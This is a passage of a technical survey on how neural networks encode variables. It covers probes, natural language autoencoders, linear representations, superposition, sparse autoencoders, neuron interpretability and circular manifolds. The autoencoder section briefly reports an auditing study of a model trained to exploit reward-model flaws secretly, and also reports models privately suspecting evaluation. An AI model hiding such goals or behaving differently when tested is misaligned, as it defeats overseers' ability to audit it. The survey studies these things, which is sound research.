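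Their simpler method avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on those labels and use it to compress the next block, up to 0.2% of the data. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the amount sent each time, until all the labels are sent. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

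Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison on ELMo's first layer, using a large probe with two hidden layers. Accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random labels, while the message lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. A second method, which directly includes the probe's weights in the message length, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. The large probe could learn both tasks, but the random labels took about five times as many bits.

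Researchers can use a strong probe and report how many examples it needed and how long the message was, which seems a better answer to the dispute than a fixed limit on the probe. For the radius encoding, a probe with a hidden layer would need somewhat more examples than it would for the slanted direction, and the message would be a little longer. Under a ban on nonlinear probes, researchers would record the variable as absent.

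The measure also has to limit the reader's running time. A program that inverts a one-way permutation by trying every string is very short, so a measure that counted only length would rate the scrambled variable as easy to read. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that finish within a time limit T, and take the one that minimises its own length plus its average loss. They call its length epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can learn. Its loss is the part that still looks random to the observer. In their experiments with 48 updates of a row of cells, language models quickly learned rule 15, which has a simple pattern, so both quantities were small. Rule 54 had a great deal of structure for the models to learn. The models made no progress on rule 30, even though a transformer had predicted eight updates of the same rule almost perfectly.

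### A reader that writes English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a much stronger reader in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two language models together, each starting as a copy of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

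Untrained copies write nonsense because they have never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so training starts with examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Training then continues without examples. In each step, the verbaliser writes several descriptions z of an activation h, and the reconstructor adjusts its weights to rebuild h from them. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser favour descriptions with a small error ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from its earlier style.

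The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the examples and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers it only slightly, so the descriptions don't seem to rely on a private code between the two models.

The descriptions have helped with real investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In ten of sixteen evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions suggesting that the model suspected a test. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected one.

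The researchers also gave the autoencoder to an automated auditor, which had to discover why a modified Claude model behaved oddly. The model's makers had trained it on documents about the flaws of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and had taught it to exploit those flaws secretly. With the autoencoder, the auditor could find the cause without access to the training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the modified model, so it might have drawn the answer from traces of those documents in its own weights instead of from the activations. The activations must have contributed something, though, because verbalisers trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those trained on a later layer did not.

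### Whether the descriptions are true

Reconstruction rewards a description, true or false, for helping to rebuild an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model had read, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. They advise readers to trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring words.

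Outside tests have been less reassuring. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Some unsupported claims may be true of the model's plans, which the source text can't confirm. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders themselves, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

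They also found that the reward can miss information in a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, so it conveys one bit. But left and right cancel out, so the best single reconstruction is no better than it would be without the description. For the same reason, a logistic probe extracts zero bits from the signs encoding. Rewarding descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations instead kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims.

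Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can pick out an activation while describing it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released autoencoder, using the autoencoder's reconstructor to score descriptions. An activation's own description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. However, the test assumes that the original description is true. If most of its details were already false, as Lek and colleagues' results suggest, some comparisons may have been between two false claims.

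The examples used to start training may influence the descriptions too much. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the researchers asked Claude for implausible statements about the text and started training from those. Lek and colleagues summarise a study by Zhang and Turner, which found that different starting points led to similar reconstruction even though the descriptions differed in plausibility. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is right. More training doesn't reliably fix this either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their tests improved early in training but some auditing scores could fall later. Mossing also worked on the original autoencoders.

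Pimentel and colleagues' objection applies here too, since even a true description may only repeat the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the input text matched or beat earlier tools of this kind at extracting facts. A harder test is to predict what a model would do if its prompt were different. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a predictor the transcript and up to five uses of a tool such as a natural language autoencoder. According to *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools added nothing to these predictions beyond what the model's written reasoning provided. So far, the autoencoders look most useful for suggesting hypotheses that an investigator can check by other means.

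### The network's own later layers

All the readers so far are outsiders. A natural alternative is to ask what the rest of the network can read, since only that can affect its output. Anthropic researchers built a reader from a model's later layers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a small change in an activation h at layer ℓ would change the final layer's activations, at the same word and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts:

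J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

This matrix J_ℓ, the Jacobian lens, replaces all the layers after ℓ. The model's usual last step then converts J_ℓh into a ranking of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five with instructions to introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

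The researchers use the name J-space for activations along a few of the lens's word directions at a time. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but did poorly at more complex reasoning. They compare the J-space to a "global workspace", neuroscience's term for a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and the later layers evidently use much that the lens doesn't show, probably including a good deal of ordinary grammar.

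The toy examples suggest that a lens built from the network's own layers can miss some of the same encodings as a logistic probe. Suppose the next layer reads the signs encoding with the two neurons described earlier, whose total is |a₁ + a₂|. Increasing a₁ and a₂ raises the total at (1, 1) and lowers it by the same amount at (−1, −1), so the two effects cancel in the average. The singular corners contribute nothing under the usual convention for slopes at a threshold. The averaged matrix is therefore zero, even though the next layer reads grammatical number perfectly. The effects also cancel around the circles of the radius encoding.

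Using the later layers unchanged as the reader would remove this blind spot, but it would measure something different. Usable information is the best result over a family of readers, so it measures what some reader in that family could extract. The later layers are one fixed function, which may not use a variable that a slightly different function of the same size could easily extract. Explaining the network's behaviour requires knowing what that one function does with the variable. An auditor checking whether a model represents a request as dangerous can use a probe whether or not the later layers use that information.

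## Variables as directions in activation space

Every neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives. If a variable lies along a direction, any later neuron can read it with one suitable set of weights, which is the simplest reason to expect networks to use directions. The observation behind the idea dates from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that in one network's word vectors "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its current wording in 2022, writing that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025, though the phrase doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

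### Four claims under one name

In the table, h is an activation, and the example is again whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

| Claim | Formula | What it means for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | h(plural) − h(singular) ≈ v for every matched pair of inputs | Adding v to the activation for "the dog" gives the one for "the dogs" |
| Linear readout | w·h + b is above 0 for plural and below 0 for singular | A linear probe makes no errors |
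| Sum of directions | h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M | Number contributes its own amount z of its own direction a, whatever else the sentence contains |
| Flat subspace | The variable depends only on Ph, the projection of h onto a few dimensions | Number needs one dimension; first, second and third person could be the corners of a triangle in a plane |

Treating a relation between words as a constant offset between their vectors has had mixed results. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of one collection of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") by adding b − a to c, but fewer than 30% of a larger collection.

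A variable can have a consistent offset even when no threshold can read it out accurately. Suppose that one neuron takes the values 0, 2 and 4 for three singular sentences and 1, 3 and 5 for their plural versions. Adding 1 always turns singular into plural, but singular and plural values alternate, so no threshold classifies more than four of the six sentences correctly. The reverse also happens. If plural sentences can have any value above zero and singular ones any value below it, a threshold at zero makes no errors, but the difference between a singular sentence and its plural version varies from pair to pair.

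The subspace claim is the weakest of the four, because it specifies where a variable is but not how its values are laid out there. The activation space of a two-neuron layer is itself a plane, so even the radius and signs encodings satisfy the claim. In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers distinguish the claim that each feature has one dimension from the claim that features behave linearly, meaning that activations add when features combine and grow when a feature is more intense. They care more about the second property, because most existing methods can be adapted if some features need several dimensions, but researchers would have to start over if features don't add.

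Even if a variable has both a readout and an offset, the direction for reading it may differ from the direction for changing it. Suppose later layers read number from a₁ + a₂ and tense from a₂ alone. The readout direction for number is (1, 1), but adding (1, 1) to an activation also changes the tense. To change number alone, we have to add a multiple of (1, 0). Park and colleagues (2024) showed how to reconcile the two directions by redefining the inner product. In this example, the inner product of p and q becomes p₁q₁ + p₁q₂ + p₂q₁ + 2p₂q₂. The product of an activation with (1, 0) is then a₁ + a₂, the number readout, and its product with (−1, 1), the direction that changes only tense, is a₂, the tense readout.

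Park and colleagues call this a causal inner product. Under the one they used, the directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, were nearly perpendicular in the language model LLaMA-2. Lee and colleagues cite later work that weakens this evidence, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### All features or some

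Smith (2024) distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses lie along directions, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version is almost certainly false, since researchers have found counterexamples such as the days of the week, which networks can represent as points on a circle.

The weak version, that some features are represented as directions, is true. In the studies that Lee and colleagues collect, researchers found directions for features such as the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, political leaning and refusal to answer. But no failed experiment could refute a claim about "some" features, and a direction for sentiment is hardly evidence of one for danger. Even a feature with the same name may differ between studies. Park and colleagues studied gender as the change from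 "king" to "queen", while researchers at Anthropic studied it as bias in sentences about nurses. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset, so that an experiment can prove it wrong.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) partly answered the question of which variables a network stores along directions. In two language models, GPT-J and OLMo, they found linear encodings of relations whose two terms often appear together in the training text, such as a country and its capital. They found none for relations whose terms appear together less often, such as a company and its chief executive.

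### Why training might produce directions

The best-developed explanation starts from a language model's last step. The model multiplies its final activation h by a vector u for each word in its vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities in such a way that

log [P("are") / P("is")] = h·(u_are − u_is).

The model's design makes the right-hand side a linear readout. If the model has learned to predict "are" over "is" after plural subjects and the reverse after singular ones, the difference between the two word vectors must therefore be a direction that separates plural from singular in the final activation.

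The algebra doesn't guarantee that the difference vector between "was" and "were" points in the same direction as the one between "has" and "have". Park and colleagues also claim that such differences share a direction, and found this in LLaMA-2 for gender, plurality, translation and capitals, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual training objective and gradient descent together cause these differences to align.

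Both groups' proofs cover only the final activation, as Lee and colleagues stress, but much of the evidence comes from other layers. Probes and interventions for sentiment work best in the middle of the network and get worse towards the end. The middle layers are less constrained to use directions than the last one, because the neurons that read them apply a nonlinear function after taking a weighted sum. In the toy layer, two or three such neurons were enough to read an encoding that has no direction.

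A separate line of work, mostly from theoretical neuroscience, explains directions by the number of tasks a network has to perform. Johnston and Fusi (2023) trained networks to answer many yes/no questions about the same few hidden quantities, and found that the networks came to lay those quantities out along directions. A simplified case shows why. Let the quantities be x₁ and x₂, and suppose that the log-odds of the right answers to two questions are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A network that gets both probabilities right through a linear last step has w₁·h = x₁ + x₂ and w₂·h = x₁ − x₂. Adding these and halving gives

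x₁ = ½(w₁ + w₂)·h,

so x₁ has a linear readout although neither question asked about it. Vafidis and colleagues proved a result of this kind for networks that must collect noisy evidence over time. Good answers to enough different questions fix the position of the hidden state, much as distances to several landmarks fix a position on a map.

Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) proved that, in the networks they analysed, every optimal solution represents the variables that the tasks depend on as directions in the last hidden layer. This is encouraging for language models, because predicting the next word in billions of contexts is plausibly a very large collection of tasks. However, the theory covers only optimal solutions to tasks that depend directly on the variables. A real model has seen too little of some variables to reach such solutions, as Merullo and colleagues' results on rare relations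 illustrate.

### Othello: the right variable

If directions arise for the variables that a network's answers depend on, a researcher who probes for a slightly different variable may find no direction. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, the Othello model described earlier. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model receives only a list of squares, such as "D3, C5", and has to predict a legal next move.

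Whether a linear probe can read a variable accurately can depend on how the variable is defined. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained the first transformer on Othello games to study this, found that linear probes for the colour of each square did poorly and probes with a hidden layer did well, which suggested a nonlinear encoding. When Nanda and colleagues replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours", the accuracy of linear probes rose from 62–75% to 99%.

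Colour combines "mine or yours" with whose turn it is, much as the signs encoding combines two signs. Whether colour looks linear also depends on the positions tested. On black's turns, a disc is black exactly when it belongs to the player to move, so a linear probe trained only on those turns would read colour as well as it reads "mine". The same probe would get every disc wrong on white's turns. This illustrates why Lee and colleagues want the dataset to be part of the hypothesis.

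The model may represent discs as "mine" and "yours" because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent, whatever their colours. This lets it use the same calculation for both players, while representing discs as black and white would require two calculations or an extra conversion step. Nanda and colleagues also found that they could change the model's moves by adding vectors for "mine" and "yours" to its activations, so these directions affect the model's output as well as being readable by a probe.

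This success carries a risk for the hypothesis, because whenever a probe fails, a defender can look for another variable that works. For the signs encoding, for instance, a defender could say that the layer's real variables are the signs of a₁ and a₂, which both have perfect linear readouts, and that number is only a by-product. A replacement chosen only because a probe scored well would not be convincing, but the one in Othello is, because a single redefinition works for the whole board and the rules give an independent reason for it.

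### More features than dimensions

A language model seems to need far more features than there are numbers in an activation. If every feature's direction were perpendicular to all the others, a layer with 4,096 numbers could hold at most 4,096 features. Superposition is the proposal that networks exceed this limit by using nearly perpendicular directions, and that they rely on few features being active at the same time.

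Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with two neurons that hold five concepts. If the concepts' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation with a concept's direction gives that concept's reading, and the concept counts as present if its reading is above 0.5. When one concept is active, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two readings are cos 144° = −0.81, so only the active concept counts as present.

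Two active neighbours are also read correctly, because each reads 1.31 and nothing else is above zero. But if the active concepts are two corners apart, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the corner between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The reader then misses both active concepts and reports an inactive one. Superposition works in this layer only if such pairs are rarely active together.

In a large space there is much more room. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d, so if k features are active, the interference on each reading is about √(k/d). Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derives how many dimensions are enough. Without noise, all m readings are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

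d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ).

For 100,000 features with 20 active at a time, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 2,690 dimensions. Doubling the number of features to 200,000 adds only about 110 dimensions, whereas doubling the number active at a time doubles the dimensions required. So a network can represent many features as long as only a few are active at a time.

The guarantee applies to a typical combination of features. If a linear reader has to work for every possible combination, the number of dimensions grows roughly with k² instead of k. The calculation also assumes random directions, whereas trained networks seem to learn directions that suit the data. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can share much of a direction because they usually occur together and then reinforce each other. This overlap makes unusual combinations, such as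 Christmas in July, harder to read.

A nonlinear reader can recover features from fewer dimensions than a linear one by estimating the strongest features, subtracting them and repeating this on the remainder. Transformers can carry out this kind of repeated correction. A model could therefore store features as a plain sum of directions but pack them so tightly that no single weighted sum of the activations cleanly recovers any one of them. This would satisfy the sum version of the hypothesis but not the readout version.

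### Finding the directions without labels

A probe can only find a variable that someone has already named. Superposition suggests a way to find unnamed features, because a sum of a few directions from a large set leaves a statistical trace. A sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to take activations apart and rebuild them, uses this trace.

Researchers first choose the number of directions m, usually much larger than the number of neurons, and the number k that may be active at once. For an activation h, the autoencoder computes m weighted sums, replaces negative ones with zero (ReLU) and keeps only the k largest (TopK). It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the k chosen directions, each multiplied by its value. In symbols,

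ẑ = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b))) and ĥ = W_dec ẑ + b,

where b is a constant vector and the columns of W_dec are the learned directions. Training adjusts all of these to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small over many millions of activations. Finally, people or other models read the texts on which each direction is active and try to say what they have in common.

Anthropic (2023) helped popularise the method, arguing that individual neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. In a later experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, its researchers found a direction that was active when the Golden Gate Bridge was mentioned. When they increased its value, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

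Researchers soon questioned whether the directions an autoencoder learns reflect the network more than the autoencoder's own settings. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn partly different directions. Larger autoencoders also tend to split features. A small one might have a feature for words that begin with "a", while a larger one might have separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" but no general feature for "a".

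### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that these doubts are compatible with a fixed set of true features. They take as an axiom the sum version of the hypothesis, in which every activation is h = Az and the columns of A are the directions of M "atoms". They also assume that at most K entries of z are above zero, and that A keeps different combinations of atoms far enough apart for z to be recovered.

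Their first theorem shows that, if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, this description is the only efficient one. No other dictionary describes every activation exactly while using fewer than K directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M directions in total must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once. They compare this to a person describing the view from a window, a tree beside a sidewalk. The single word "sidewalktree" saves space, but describing a tree alone then takes two words instead of one, "nosidewalk sidewalktree".

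Real autoencoders are too small to hold all the atoms, and they rebuild activations only approximately. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. A near-optimal dictionary with m directions recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

for a constant C that doesn't depend on m. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover the same common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is fairly weak. If the r-th most common atom occurs in proportion to 1/r², it takes a dictionary 100 times as large to guarantee ten times as many atoms. Simulations did much better than this.

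Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Of the directions in the 4,096-direction autoencoders, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger autoencoder. When they instead matched directions by the texts that activate them, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

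They also trained autoencoders on different collections of text, for example with and without datasets built from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the median was 1% and the maximum was 15%. This comparison makes it unlikely that the matches merely reflect similar data.

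The most surprising prediction was that broad features lost to splitting would return in still larger dictionaries. For Gemini, the feature for words starting with "a" did get worse and then recover as the dictionaries grew. But the dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use as many directions at once as the largest ones, so splitting may come mainly from setting that limit, k, too low. Larger dictionaries also separated some features that had mixed several meanings. For example, one direction in a 4,096-direction dictionary was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate directions in the largest dictionary.

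These results make it much harder to dismiss autoencoder features as accidents of training, but they are a weaker test of the axiom. The theory predicts that "many" features persist without giving a number, so it is hard to know whether 70% is a success. The uniqueness theorem also requires the data to contain every combination of features, which natural text certainly doesn't. Embedding models may also be a favourable case, because people take dot products of their outputs, which favours linear structure much as the last step of a language model does. Running the same tests on the middle layers of a language model would give stronger evidence about the axiom.

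### The case for single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned whether autoencoders were needed at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the evidence that first convinced them that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The dispute is about the neurons inside a layer's own block, not positions in the residual stream.

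The famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes suppress it. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable. After retraining the model with newer architectural features but the same size and data, Cammarata found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons rather than ones that mixed unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds.

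The numbers are less firm for language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles", Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one treats as a single thing. Many neurons also come to detect additional things during training. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as generalisation because each step leads to something closely related.

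As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023, although press coverage compared the two. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer figure for comparison. Cammarata estimates that about 70% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. The sampling error is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise from 1.7%. Better tools and a more generous standard both could, and these figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

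Others had already begun to return to neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a language model's computations through its neurons took no more units than tracing them through autoencoder features. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's average loss by only 2.9%. A judge with a written description of a neuron could tell text that activates it from random text 95% of the time, though this is an easy test because even a vague description such as "boats" would often be enough. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired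 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

A neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so its effect may be simple even if it activates on varied inputs. As part of an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to interpret these vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two subjects that seem unrelated, the writer of the Bible's fourth Gospel and a program for cracking passwords called John the Ripper. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

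*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches. When used as vectors to steer a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained vectors.

Critics have mostly accepted the observations and disputed their importance. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. The V-shape neuron illustrates the difficulty. Almost any collection of triggers fits a broad enough description, so a description should also predict new triggers and exclude things that don't belong. Tigges and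 colleagues partly test for this, and they concede that some neurons really are mixed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a commenter called testingthewaters (2026) wants the tests repeated on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and patterns a model has to learn from its prompt.

Nanda also worries about completeness, because neurons that are harmless individually could cause harm in combination. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' workings. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the past year towards work that can help with safety within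 about 18 months.

The two sides disagree less about encoding than their argument suggests. If each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, the neurons' total contribution to the residual stream is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where the z's are the activations and the a's are the vectors. This is the sum version of the linear hypothesis, with directions that come from the network's own weights instead of a separate autoencoder. Superposition would also remain even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension, so their directions have to overlap there.

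A high-level variable can be spread across several neurons, even when each neuron is readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons stand for related concepts. In the slanted encoding of number, neither neuron is reliable on its own, and only their sum gives the answer. To tell whether a model represents a request as dangerous, an auditor with a correct description of every neuron would still have to find the right direction in activation space, which specifies the neurons to add together and their weights.

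## Variables as curved shapes in activation space

A direction suits a variable that runs from less to more, such as sentiment. It doesn't suit the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle. Sunday is next to Monday, but on a straight line running from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be the furthest apart. In the fourth view, an encoding has the same structure as its variable, so closely related values have nearby activations. The days would then lie on a loop, and other variables would have other shapes. Researchers call such a curve or curved surface a manifold.

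Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* gives a simple reason to expect the days of the week to form a loop. "Monday" appears with "Sunday" or "Tuesday" more often than with other days, and a network that learns to predict text picks up the pattern. This explains why a loop might form, but it doesn't show whether later layers depend on it.

### Days and months on circles

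Any two unrelated features can be plotted against each other in two dimensions, so a plot alone doesn't show that a feature needs both. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might be. To check for independence, they try many rotations and take the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates. For seven equally likely days on a perfect circle, this minimum is about 1.95 bits out of a possible 2.81, because knowing one coordinate always leaves at most two possible values for the other.

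"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" uses sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features, which are multi-dimensional features that can't be split into separate lower-dimensional ones. The method groups learned vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilds the activations from one group at a time and examines the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century appeared in order around circles. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

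Engels and colleagues ran the causal tests on calendar problems in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They replaced the model's own representation with a point on the circle, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes. They concluded that the models use the circles in these problems, although later work questions whether the models do the arithmetic by moving around the circles.

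They also found that phrases for early times moved a day's activation towards the previous day, and phrases for late times towards the next one, suggesting that the stretches between days might stand for times of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B and reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. The model encoded the hour mainly along a separate direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle.

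An intervention supported the same conclusion. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour it predicted. Moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by at most about a minute. Moving it the same distance off the circle, along a direction that separates early from late times, changed it by one to two hours.

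Gupta and colleagues also looked at how activations reflect uncertainty between days. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved towards the centre of the circle, staying close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, rather than around the circle towards the other day. In web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the surrounding text shifting all seven days together. Without that shared shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

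The days therefore seem to lie in order around the circle, with empty gaps between them. This is unsurprising for a variable with seven values, and it doesn't show whether the gaps would also be empty for a continuous variable such as colour.

### Counting the characters in a line

Counts have many more values than days, and a network may need to tell each count from the next. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width, such as old emails or source code. The model receives tokens with no information about their length. To break a line in the right place, it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

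Researchers wrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, then averaged an early layer's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Ten sparse autoencoder features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges get wider as the counts grow.

The curve twists because the model has to keep 150 values distinguishable in few dimensions. A straight line would either crowd the values together or require very large activations for high counts. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions separates neighbouring counts while keeping the activations about the same size.

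A linear probe still predicts the character count well, explaining 98.5% of its variance. If all counts were equally common, its typical error would be about five characters. Predicting the count with 150 separate probes, one for each value, gave about the same error. Since the two methods are about equally accurate, the better evidence for the curve comes from how the model uses it.

The model estimates the space left by comparing the count with the line width, which lies on its own curve. It does this using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier positions in the text. A head multiplies the current activation by one matrix and each earlier activation by another, then takes the dot product of the first result with each of the others. The larger the dot product, the more the head copies from that position.

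A circle shows why curves help. Put a count i at angle iθ and a line width k at angle kθ, with θ small enough that the values don't go all the way around. If the head rotates the counts by a further angle εθ, the dot product is

cos((i + ε − k)θ),

which is largest when i = k − ε. The head responds most strongly when ε characters are left, whatever the width of the line. If counts and widths lay along straight lines instead, the dot product would be i × k times a constant. This grows with both numbers and has no peak at any particular difference between them.

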